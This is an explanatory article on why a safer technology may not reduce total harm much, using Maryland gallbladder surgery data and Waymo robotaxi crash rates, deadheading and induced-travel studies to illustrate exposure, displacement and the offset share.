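# When a safer AI is deployed: effects on total harm across the whole system

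## How can a safer machine leave total harm unchanged?

Developers and regulators commonly judge an AI system's safety by the harm it causes in a fixed amount of use, such as injuries per million miles for a self-driving car or missed cancers per thousand scans for software that reads mammograms. A system that does better on such a measure than whatever it replaces is safer in that sense, but total harm may not fall. The total also depends on how much people use the system, what they would have done without it, how others behave around it, and how well users cope when it is unavailable. Doctors, economists and traffic researchers studied the difference between harm per use and total harm long before anyone put AI on the road, and one of the clearest cases comes from surgery.

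Surgeons usually treat painful gallstones by removing the gallbladder. They used to do this through a long cut in the abdomen, but from 1989 American surgeons switched rapidly to keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, in which a camera and instruments go in through small punctures. Steiner and colleagues (1994), in *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland*, examined the discharge records of all 54 acute care hospitals in the state. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying were about a fifth as high with the keyhole operation as with the open one. Mortality across both kinds of operation fell by a third, from 0.84 percent in 1989 to 0.56 percent in 1992. But the yearly rate of gallbladder removals rose by 28 percent, from 1.69 per 1,000 residents in 1987–89 to 2.17 in 1992, and the total number of operative deaths did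 not change significantly.

At the old rates, 1.69 operations per 1,000 residents with 0.84 percent mortality give 1.42 deaths a year per 100,000 residents. At the new rates, 2.17 operations with 0.56 percent mortality give 1.22, so the best estimate is a fall of about 14 percent. The calculation is rough because the older operation rate is a three-year average and the older mortality figure is for 1989 only. Maryland had some 4.8 million people, which makes this roughly 68 deaths a year against 58, and counts of that size can easily differ by ten through chance alone. "No significant change" therefore means that nobody could distinguish the fall from chance. Total deaths still seem to have fallen, but by less than half as much as the risk per operation, which fell by a third.

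Two quantities went into that sum. *Per-unit risk* is the expected harm per unit of use, here deaths per operation. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which harm can occur, here the number of operations. This split is standard in traffic research. Nilsson's *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* describes road safety by exposure, risk and consequence. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, European guidance on evaluating automated vehicles, states that the same three factors determine the number of deaths and injuries. Per-unit risk here combines risk (how often things go wrong) and consequence (how badly).

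A per-unit figure is also an average over users, and in this case the patients changed. *Indications for and Outcomes of Cholecystectomy* (Shea, Berlin and colleagues, 1998) reviewed patient charts at five community hospitals and counted 1,611 operations in 1989 and 2,031 in 1993, with nearly all of the increase among patients whose disease was uncomplicated. Adding healthier patients lowers average mortality even if the operation becomes no safer. In the extreme case, if Maryland's additional operations had carried no risk and the technique had improved nothing, mortality per operation would still have dropped from 0.84 to about 0.65 percent, with exactly as many deaths as before. The large adjusted difference between the two techniques is evidence against this extreme case, though an adjustment can only account for differences that the hospital records contain.

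There is fairly good evidence on how many gallbladder removals would have happened without laparoscopic surgery (the *counterfactual*). *Increased cholecystectomy rate after the introduction of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Legorreta et al., 1993) followed the members of one health plan from 1988 to 1992. Gallbladder removals rose, but appendix removals did not (0.76 per 1,000 members at the start, 0.73 at the end). Hernia repairs, which are about as discretionary as gallbladder removals, did not rise significantly either (2.01 and 2.19), so a general increase in demand for surgery cannot explain the pattern. Escarce (1995) found that gallbladder removals rose 22 percent among elderly Medicare patients in Pennsylvania between 1989 and 1993. The share of these patients with uncomplicated disease had been shrinking until 1989 and then grew quickly, while their ages and other illnesses did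 not change, so it looks as though surgeons had begun to operate on milder cases.

It is much less certain what would have happened to deaths without keyhole surgery. The American death rate from gallstones had been falling since at least 1950, according to Everhart, in *Gallstones*, and between 1979 and 2004 it fell from 0.82 to 0.36 per 100,000 people, or about 3 percent a year. If operative deaths in Maryland would have fallen at the same rate without keyhole surgery, about 9 points of the 14 percent fall would have happened anyway. But Escarce found that mortality after the operation was flat from 1986 to 1989, which suggests that there was no such decline in surgery at the time. Comparing deaths before and after keyhole surgery arrived cannot settle which of these trends would have continued.

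To judge a deployment, we need its *whole-system effect*, which is total harm with the deployment minus total harm without it, counted over everyone affected. RAND, an American research organisation, built its model of automated vehicle safety on this comparison. The user supplies assumptions, such as how fast driving would grow without automated vehicles and how fast ordinary cars would become safer, and the model estimates the lives lost each year with and without automated vehicles. Counting everyone affected matters as much as comparing the two futures. The Maryland figures capture only part of the whole-system effect, because they cover deaths in hospital around the operation. They leave out anyone whom an early operation saved from a later emergency, and untreated gallstones can block the bile ducts or inflame the gallbladder.

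### The accounting identity

For a machine that takes over some activity from people, the parts add up as follows:

> **change in total harm** = (new use × its risk) − (displaced use × its risk) + (change in everyone else's risk × their exposure) + (harm when the machine is absent and skills have faded)

Robotaxis, taxis that drive themselves, provide an example of each term. The first is the injuries from their crashes over all the miles they cover, including *deadheading*, the miles with no passenger aboard. The second is the injuries that their riders would have suffered or caused on the same trips by other means, such as their own cars. The third is the change in injuries among the surrounding traffic, for instance because drivers run into the back of a robotaxi that brakes more sharply than they expect. The fourth is the extra injuries when a snowstorm takes the fleet off the road and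 people who have hardly driven for two years drive themselves.

The formula is an identity, so it doesn't show how large any of these terms is, but using it means accounting for each one. Harm from trips that nobody would have made without the service (*induced demand*) appears in the first term, with no offsetting harm in the second. Where the new service replaces another activity (*displacement*), the second term uses the risk of that activity, which may differ from the risk of a human driver. Koopman and Widen (2024) make this point about public transport in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Human-driven cars are far more dangerous than mass transit, so a robotaxi that was only as safe as a human-driven car would increase the danger to every passenger it drew from a train, and the loss of passengers might also reduce funding for the safer service. This argument is about what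 could happen and is not yet backed by measurements, but it shows why "safer than a human driver" does not settle how large the second term is, or whether it outweighs the first. Changes in behavior also affect the total. If drivers take more risks once they feel protected, as the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 about mandatory car safety equipment, the resulting harm appears in the first term when they are using the new machine and in the third when they are not.

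In an invented example, a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles a year and causes 0.5 injuries per million miles, half the rate of the city's human drivers, for a total of 50 injuries. It displaces 80 million miles of human driving at 1 injury per million miles, which avoids 80 injuries. The remaining 20 million miles are induced trips and deadheading. Other drivers cover a billion miles, and their injury rate rises by 0.01 per million miles, which adds 10 injuries. Faded skills add another 5. The net change is 50 − 80 + 10 + 5 = −15, or 15 fewer injuries. If 20 million of the displaced miles came from trains, at 0.1 injuries per million miles, instead of from cars, the fleet would avoid 62 injuries instead of 80. The city would then have 3 more injuries than it would have had without the fleet, although the robotaxis are as safe as before.

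### The offset share and the break-even point

Economists have a ready-made measure for this kind of loss. When a machine becomes more energy-efficient, people tend to use it more, and some of the expected saving disappears; this is the rebound effect. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, express it as the percentage of the forecast saving that is lost to such responses. In their example an air conditioner uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year and a better model should save 10. If its owner runs it more and uses up 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10 percent. The same measure carries over to safety as the *offset share*:

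> **offset share** = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected with use and behaviour fixed)

In the invented city, a forecaster who held everything else fixed would have halved the risk on 80 million miles of human driving and predicted 40 fewer injuries. The actual reduction was 15, so the offset share is 1 − 15/40, or about 63 percent. Including the train passengers raises it to 108 percent. Any figure above 100 percent means that total harm has risen, which energy economists call backfire. William Stanley Jevons raised that possibility for industrial energy use in 1865, and Gillingham and colleagues conclude that existing research gives it little support. That is only mildly reassuring, because the energy figures mostly measure how people respond to lower fuel bills, while a rider choosing a robotaxi sees the fare and the waiting time and probably doesn't know the crash rate.

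They also draw a useful distinction between a gain in efficiency alone, with everything else about the product held constant, and a gain that comes with other changes. Keyhole surgery, an example of the second kind, promised smaller wounds and a quicker recovery as well as a lower chance of death, and patients may well have chosen it for the recovery. Their reasons don't change the effect on the whole system, since the extra operations carry risk either way, but they matter a good deal for prediction. A forecaster who considers only how people respond to safety will underestimate how far use can grow.

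How much growth does it take to cancel a gain? Suppose that people use a machine for *U* units at a risk of *r* each, so that harm is *U* × *r*. A new version cuts the risk by a fraction *s*, to (1 − *s*) × *r*, and use grows by a factor *k*. Harm is now *k* × *U* × (1 − *s*) × *r*. It equals the old harm when *k* × (1 − *s*) = 1, that is, when

> ***k* = 1/(1 − *s*)**

Below that point, the offset share from volume alone is (*k* − 1) × (1 − *s*)/*s*. In Maryland, where *s* was one third and *k* was 1.28, growth in surgery offset 56 percent of the expected gain. Surgery would have had to grow by 50 percent to cancel the whole gain.

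| Cut in per-unit risk | Use must grow by a factor of | Offset share if use grows by 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 100% |
| 33% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 25% |
| 80% | 5 | 6% |
| 95% | 20 | 1% |

Increased use can easily cancel a small safety gain. If keyhole surgery had cut deaths per operation by 20 percent instead of 33, the actual growth in operations in Maryland would have raised total deaths by about 3 percent. But a vehicle that really is 95 percent safer than what it replaces would lose its advantage through extra miles only if driving increased twentyfold, and nobody expects better cars to increase a city's driving that much. This is one reason it matters so much whether the published crash rates of robotaxis are right.

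The calculation assumes that the extra use carries the same risk as the rest, that the old activity was uniformly as dangerous as *r*, and that nobody else's risk changes. If the second assumption is false, a large gain can vanish without any growth in use. In the invented city, the train causes a tenth as many injuries per mile as the human driver, so a robotaxi that is 80 percent safer than that driver is still twice as dangerous as the train.

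### Total harm and total welfare

A deployment that raises total harm isn't necessarily bad, because more use normally means that more people are getting something they want. A patient who used to put up with painful gallstone attacks because she feared open surgery more than the stones may now choose the keyhole operation. This adds a small risk of death to the total, but she is quite possibly better off. *Burden of gallstone disease in the United States population* (Unalp-Arida and Ruhl, 2024) reports that American surgeons now remove some 934,000 gallbladders a year, about 95 percent of them by keyhole, and that death rates from gallstone disease are declining. Judging all that surgery by its operative deaths alone would ignore what patients gain from it.

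Gillingham and colleagues argue from welfare economics that when people use something more because it has improved, their choice shows that they gain from it, so the extra use can lower overall welfare only if the harm it does to others exceeds those gains. The argument applies to safety with two reservations. First, it assumes that people know the risk they are accepting, which is doubtful for a patient who relies on the advice of the surgeon who will operate. Escarce accordingly left open whether operating on milder cases was good until costs and recovery had been properly weighed. Second, it matters who bears the harm. A passenger who takes an extra robotaxi ride accepts some danger in exchange for the trip, but the ride also endangers pedestrians, who don't benefit from it.

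## How do we know a machine is safer per unit, and what does the figure leave out?

Per-unit risk is the easiest part of the accounting identity to measure, and robotaxis are the best-measured case. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and, unlike its rivals, publishes their mileage in enough detail for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. The latest figures on its public safety hub, announced in September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 percent fewer crashes both for those in which an airbag went off and for those in which anyone was hurt.

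These percentages rest on counts of very different sizes. The 95 percent reduction means that Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. For injuries of any severity, the numbers are roughly 183 and 1,024. Three is a small count, but chance can't explain much of the gap. Even if the long-run figure were nine, the reduction would still be about 85 percent. The reliability of the results therefore depends mostly on the 58 and the 1,024, which are estimates, not observed counts.

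### How to build a human benchmark

Those two numbers come from a *human benchmark*, an estimate of how often human drivers crash in comparable conditions. The comparison needs a kind of crash that is recorded for both human drivers and self-driving cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of their self-driving cars, and until June 2025 this covered almost any contact. More than half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. Comparing the two sets of records directly would therefore count minor robotaxi crashes but miss many similar crashes by human drivers, so Waymo compares crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which are harder to overlook.

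The next step is to count the passenger vehicles in police crash records for the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways, and divide by the miles people drove on the remaining roads. The calculation has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that collides with somebody after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but would look twice as bad if we compared it with the rate per crash.

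Crash rates also vary within a city and are higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles that it drives there. For injury crashes it also corrects for under-reporting, using a national estimate that 32 percent of them never reach the police. That would make the true number 1/0.68, or 1.47, times the reported one. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The estimate may not fit every city. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which people probably under-report as well, so those two results may understate the reduction.

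Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object touches one of its cars, moving or stopped, and classifies it by the worst injury to anyone involved. Counting crashes regardless of fault avoids arguments about blame and matches how the police records count human drivers' crashes.

The hub's benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are yearly averages. This matters because Waymo's cars do four times as large a share of their driving overnight as people do, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, fills this gap with hourly traffic data from a commercial supplier. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crashed at 2 to 4.8 times their average rate on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. People who drove in the same places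 and hours as Waymo's cars would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes, 86 percent fewer airbag crashes and 90 percent fewer serious crashes than this higher benchmark, which accounts for where and when they drove. Compared with the plain county average, they would have had only 69 to 75 percent fewer injury crashes. That reduction is still large, so the finding doesn't depend on the adjustment, but the choice of benchmark could easily create or erase a 20 percent advantage.

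### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from 1,692 federal crash reports covering July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they merged duplicates. They dropped 239 incidents in which the car was off the public road, a human was driving, or there was no real crash, such as when a parking gate came down on a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such an incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side.

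They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 1.28 incidents per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in half a million miles.

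The 68 percent reduction is sensitive to how the researchers read the reports. Only 25 of the 64 were a clear "yes", and counting those alone would make the reduction 88 percent. But the federal data mention police involvement in 16 percent of the incidents that the researchers coded "no", 42 percent of the "maybes" and 68 percent of the "yeses". If these shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 incidents, which would lower the reduction to 59 percent. That figure is pessimistic, since police involvement doesn't always lead to a crash report. It seems safe to say that the cars crash less than half as often as people do, but not that the reduction is exactly 68 percent.

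Teoh and colleagues spend much of their paper on problems with the federal crash data. The regulator makes companies report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. One crash may produce several records, companies can black out their descriptions, and the injury categories don't match those that the police use. They ask for one marked record per crash, standard codes, and compulsory mileage figures by month and place. They admit that having three people read every description is unsustainable as fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

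### Why 68 percent and 82 percent are both right

| Comparison | Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's hub, 271 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Waymo's hub, 271 million miles | Airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Waymo's hub, 271 million miles | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
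| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

The 68 percent figure covers all crashes that a person would report, and two thirds of Waymo's crashes in that group hurt nobody. The 82 percent figure covers only crashes that hurt someone. When Teoh and colleagues compared only injury crashes, they got 81 percent, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different kinds of crashes.

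The match between 81 and 82 is less impressive because the underlying rates are far apart. Waymo's hub includes any alleged injury, adds unreported human crashes and gives extra weight to dense streets, while the institute left out minor complaints of pain and averaged over whole urban areas. The hub's rates for Waymo and for human drivers are both about two and a half times the institute's, so the ratio between them is nearly the same. The choice of area makes a large difference in San Francisco, where the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles on the hub and 1.27 in the institute's data, whose urban area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate in both, by 90 percent on the hub and 76 percent in the institute's data.

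Injuries fall by more than crashes do partly because many of the cars are empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, and 25 of those 31 injured no one, compared with 18 of the 33 with people aboard. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent analysis of the federal reports for all companies, found that 28 percent of the more severe crashes with driverless cars injured someone, against 66 percent for human drivers. Looking only at occupied cars closed about 42 percent of that gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not a seat is occupied, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain the whole result, but it does not show that a passenger is 82 percent less likely to be hurt on a given trip, because it counts crashes rather than injured passengers.

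### What the critics dispute

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected several transport researchers' doubts six months before the institute's study came out. Waymo's cars had by then driven 127 million miles and had been in two fatal crashes, without being directly responsible for either. One of the researchers, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is a higher death rate than the American average of about one per 80 million miles. But at the average rate we would expect 1.6 deaths over that distance, and two or more would occur by chance nearly half the time. The national average also includes freeways, and fatal crashes are 2.3 times as frequent per mile on surface streets, where Waymo did this driving. The comparison is therefore no evidence in either direction, and Raifman agreed that Waymo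 had not driven far enough for clear conclusions. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that will take about 2 billion miles.

Waymo accepts that it cannot yet draw statistically firm conclusions about deaths alone. Its 95 percent figure combines deaths and serious injuries. With so few serious crashes, a high death rate seems unlikely, but the result for deaths could still differ from the result for serious injuries. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, suspects that robotaxi passengers don't wear their seat belts, which would make a given collision deadlier. Teoh and colleagues found at least one unbelted person in 5 of the 33 occupied cars, too few cases to show whether he is right.

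Liu also complained that the evidence came from the company itself. The institute's study partly addresses this, since the institute chose its own benchmark and judged each crash itself, but it still took the mileage from Waymo and the crash descriptions from the companies. The descriptions are a weak point. Jang had a language model read them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7 of these. Jang thinks the model adopted the companies' framing, and human readers may do the same.

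Jang's analysis of rear-end crashes avoids both problems by using recorded points of contact instead of mileage. In a rear-end crash between two vehicles, one strikes and the other is struck, so across human drivers the two roles are equally common. Driverless cars struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Misreported mileage could not produce this ratio. Abrupt braking could, by causing the cars to be hit more often, but Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were rear-ended more often per mile than Waymo's cars, though the difference could have been due to chance.

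Koopman argues that companies should restart the mileage count after each major software update, because the old record may be little evidence of how safe the new software is. Waymo answers that it tests every major release and that smaller samples would be less precise. Restarting seems practical for injuries. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, and in 10 million miles human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 7 at their present rate, which is a clear enough difference. If the count restarted, however, we would have no answer on deaths for years.

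The most persistent objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog NYC titled an article *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*. Teoh and colleagues regard "how do people drive?" and "how well could a person drive?" as equally legitimate questions. Waymo defends the average as the status quo that its cars enter, and says nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It does use a hypothetical driver who is unimpaired and watching the road as a standard when it tests its software. An insurance study described by Waymo also compared its cars with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment. The reduction in injury claims was 90 percent compared with those models and 92 percent compared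 with all human-driven cars.

To match the injury rate that Waymo reports on the hub, careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average, and we don't know whether they are. For estimating the effect on total harm, a better comparison than either the average or the ideal driver is the person who would otherwise have driven the trip. More than half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided in its time-of-day study, 189 of 359, fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when many human drivers are tired or drunk. The average understates the benefit if a passenger at 2 a.m. would otherwise have driven home drunk from a bar, but overstates it if the alternative was a sober Uber driver. Waymo says that there are no public data good enough to build a benchmark for ride-hail drivers.

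### What a rate per mile cannot show

*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile had fallen. That rate doesn't measure how much human driving those miles replaced, or how many of them carried a passenger. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

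Zipper calculates that if cars are 20 percent safer but total driving increases by 30 percent, crashes rise by 4 percent. Waymo replies that its cars are more than 80 percent safer, so total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent before crashes increased. This arithmetic is wrong, and in one respect it understates Waymo's case. At an 82 percent lower risk, the fleet could drive about five and a half miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. But if its miles replaced no human driving, every mile would add to the total.

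The hub also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the cyclist's injury doesn't count against Waymo. This rule makes the comparison fair, but it hides some of the effects robotaxis have on surrounding traffic. Harms without a collision, such as the delay when a stalled robotaxi blocks an ambulance, don't appear at all.

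None of this makes the crash rates wrong, and the evidence for them is strong by the standards of road safety research. They support the claim that one company's cars had far fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles, on surface streets in the cities where the company has driven enough to measure.

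## Does a safer service get used more, and what does it replace?

Whether a robotaxi ride reduces a city's injuries depends on what the passenger would otherwise have done. A ride that replaces a drive prevents much more harm than one that replaces a bus trip. If the passenger would have stayed home, the ride is induced demand and prevents none. To estimate the effect on total injuries, we need to know how common each kind of ride is and how far the cars drive between rides.

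### Miles with nobody aboard

Deadheading is the best documented part of this, because California makes robotaxi companies report it. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up Waymo's monthly filings with the state from August 2023, when the company began full-time commercial service in San Francisco, to December 2025. They cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. The filings separate the miles driven while waiting for a request, on the way to a pick-up, and with a passenger. Passengers were aboard for 53.6 percent of the miles.

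That share rose from 36 percent in the first month as the service grew, but it has stayed between 55 and 57 percent since mid-2025. Empty driving fell from about 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8, and the average wait between passengers was down to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, probably because a larger fleet usually has a car near the next customer. But the share of miles that cars drove while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. Passenger trips also became longer as Waymo moved into suburbs and onto freeways, but this hardly changed the overall ratio.

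Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from much the same evidence. Empty miles fell from about 63 to 44 percent of all miles after 2023, and Riggs argues that researchers should treat a robotaxi fleet as a system that adapts rather than assume a fixed level of waste. The newest figures fit a plateau better, because the empty share has not fallen any further in more than a year of growth. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far, according to Hubbard, yet nearly half of its miles that quarter were still empty.

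Human drivers for Uber and Lyft also drive between customers, and Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40 percent of their miles are without a paying passenger, which is close to Waymo's figure. The share seems to be lower in New York. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, which the advocacy group Open Plans produced with researchers at Hunter College, compares the two services, and Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* gives the figures. For every mile with a passenger, a Waymo in California drives 0.71 miles empty and a New York ride-hailing car drives 0.49. At those rates, Waymos would drive 14.8 percent more miles to move the same passengers the same distance (1.71 miles instead of 1.49 for each mile with a passenger).

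The gap could be wider in practice, because robotaxis in California spend about 58 percent of their empty time parked and New York has few free spaces. The report estimates that every 1 percent cut in parked time would add 1.5 percent to empty driving. Waymo replied that its empty driving is falling and that it has a strong incentive to reduce it further because it owns the cars. It also pointed out that its national fleet was about 3,500 cars, while New York has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers.

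An extra 15 percent of driving makes little difference to injuries, though it is a reasonable worry for a congested city. If the cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, they would still have 79 percent fewer for the same passenger miles. This assumes that ride-hailing drivers crash as often as everyone else. Open Plans says ride-hailing drivers are safer than everyday drivers and wants the city to require a comparison between them and the cars.

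### Would people travel more?

Self-driving cars could also lead people to travel more. A commuter who can work or sleep in the car loses less by living an hour from the office, and a person who can't drive gains a way to get around. In *Navigating the Future of Transportation* (2026), Naz and Mattingly, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, combined 195 estimates from 26 articles. They found an average increase of 5.95 percent in total driving, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*. Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, reports that the increase was about 5.3 percent for shared vehicles and 6.9 percent for unshared ones.

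Nordqvist rightly warns that this is an average of research estimates, and that nobody has measured such an increase from today's robotaxis. *Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock* (2026) calls the 26 studies empirical, but Riggs went through them and found mostly simulations, along with travel surveys from before ride-hailing became common. In a typical simulation, the researcher assumes that an hour in the car has become less of a burden, and the simulated travellers drive more as a result. That assumption determines the direction of the result, and the size depends heavily on the number the researcher chose. The assumption may well be right, since people generally do more of something when it gets easier. But if it is wrong, averaging 195 estimates won't correct the error, because most of them share it.

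Estimates also vary widely around the average. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites a 2019 study by Taiebat and colleagues that estimated household driving would increase by 2 to 47 percent. According to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026), Naz and Mattingly warn that empty trips could as much as double the distance a city's population drives in a day.

Researchers in California gave people a chauffeur so that they could observe how self-driving cars might change travel instead of assuming it. Like a fully self-driving car, a chauffeur takes over the driving, runs errands alone and goes home when nobody needs the car. Harb, Xiao and colleagues first tried this for a week with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, in *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Cars*. The distance driven rose by 83 percent, according to Brasuell (2019) in *Study Finds a Way to Duplicate the Effect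 of Self-Driving Cars*.

In the larger experiment, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*) gave 43 households around Sacramento a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. Thirty-four households had the chauffeur for one week and nine for two. All the households supplied their own car and paid for fuel, parking and tolls as usual, so only the driving was free. The researchers tracked the households' phones and vehicles and compared the chauffeur weeks with the weeks before and after, and with a week they had recorded in 2018.

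Driving rose by 60 percent, or by 33 percent without counting trips with only the chauffeur in the car. Those trips were usually to collect somebody or to return home after dropping them off. Some commuters who had taken the bus or train to downtown Sacramento now went by car and sent it home to avoid paying for parking.

Very little of that 33 percent came from new outings. Excluding the solo trips, the number of trips by all means of transport rose by 3 percent, which could easily be chance. With chauffeurs, people instead took longer car trips, by 17 percent on average, and used other transport less. Transit trips fell by 71 percent, ride-hailing by 58 percent and cycling by 37 percent. Walking fell by 13 percent, which is within the range of chance.

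The increase in driving also varied widely between households. Those that had driven less than 127 miles a week increased their driving by 137 percent, while those that had driven more than 243 miles added only 27 percent. Elderly participants drove 121 percent more. One of them wrote to the researchers after two days that she had already been to two places she would never have driven to on her own. In another household, a person who couldn't drive because of a disability had depended on transit for every trip, and the chauffeur cut a one-hour commute in half. These extra miles add to exposure, but they are also much of the reason for wanting the technology.

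The 60 percent figure is uncertain. The researchers invited 862 households, and those that took part were unusually well educated and keen on self-driving cars. A third said they had moved activities into the chauffeur week, although their travel in the surrounding weeks was not noticeably lower than normal. Leaving out trips that started or ended outside the Sacramento region reduces the increase to 44 percent. But 70 percent said they would have used a real self-driving car more. Some felt awkward about keeping the chauffeur up late, and everyone had to book the hours in advance. The experiment also imitated a car that people own, whereas a robotaxi charges a fare for each ride, which should discourage people from sending it on minor errands.

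Even 60 percent more driving would not undo a safety gain as large as Waymo's. By the break-even formula, if risk is 82 percent lower, 6 percent more driving would offset about 1 percent of the expected gain, and 60 percent more would offset about 13 percent. But if a car were only 20 percent safer than a human driver, 60 percent more driving would raise total harm by 28 percent. The offset could be larger if people use the cars for long trips on rural roads, where Waymo has little record.

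### What do the trips replace?

Researchers have studied this question in most detail for Uber and Lyft. Giller, Young and Circella (2024), in *Correlates of Modal Substitution and Induced Travel of Ridehailing in California*, analysed travel diaries in which riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, San Diego, and Los Angeles and Orange counties recorded 7,333 ride-hailing trips between November 2018 and November 2019. The riders also said what they would have done without the service. About 47 percent of the trips replaced transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, according to UC Davis' *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options*, and another 5.8 percent would not have happened. By subtraction, the other 47 percent or so replaced other car travel, such as driving alone or taking a taxi.

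Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* reports that transit was the most common alternative to Uber and Lyft rides, at around 30 percent. Longer rides were less likely to replace transit, walking or cycling. People without a car were among the least likely to say they would have stayed at home, which suggests that many of their rides were necessary. These findings rely on people's own accounts of what they would have done, and they describe California before the pandemic.

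The survey also describes customers of human drivers, so it could not include one obvious alternative for a robotaxi passenger, an ordinary Uber. If most Waymo rides replaced Uber rides, their effect on total driving would be small. There is some evidence on whether they do, but it is mixed.

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow 268 Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, their rides with all three companies rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person. Uber customers in the same cities who never tried Waymo fell from 12.9 rides to 11.4. The two groups cut their Uber trips at nearly the same rate, 13.8 and 13.2 percent. On the face of it, Waymo rides added to Uber rides rather than replacing them.

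Two problems weaken the conclusion that Waymo creates travel. First, the new customers chose to use Waymo. Somebody whose car breaks down, or who starts going out more, will take more rides of every kind and is also more likely to try a new service. Second, a ride that did not replace an Uber may have replaced another kind of trip. Receipts from three companies cannot show whether the passenger would otherwise have driven, taken the train or stayed at home.

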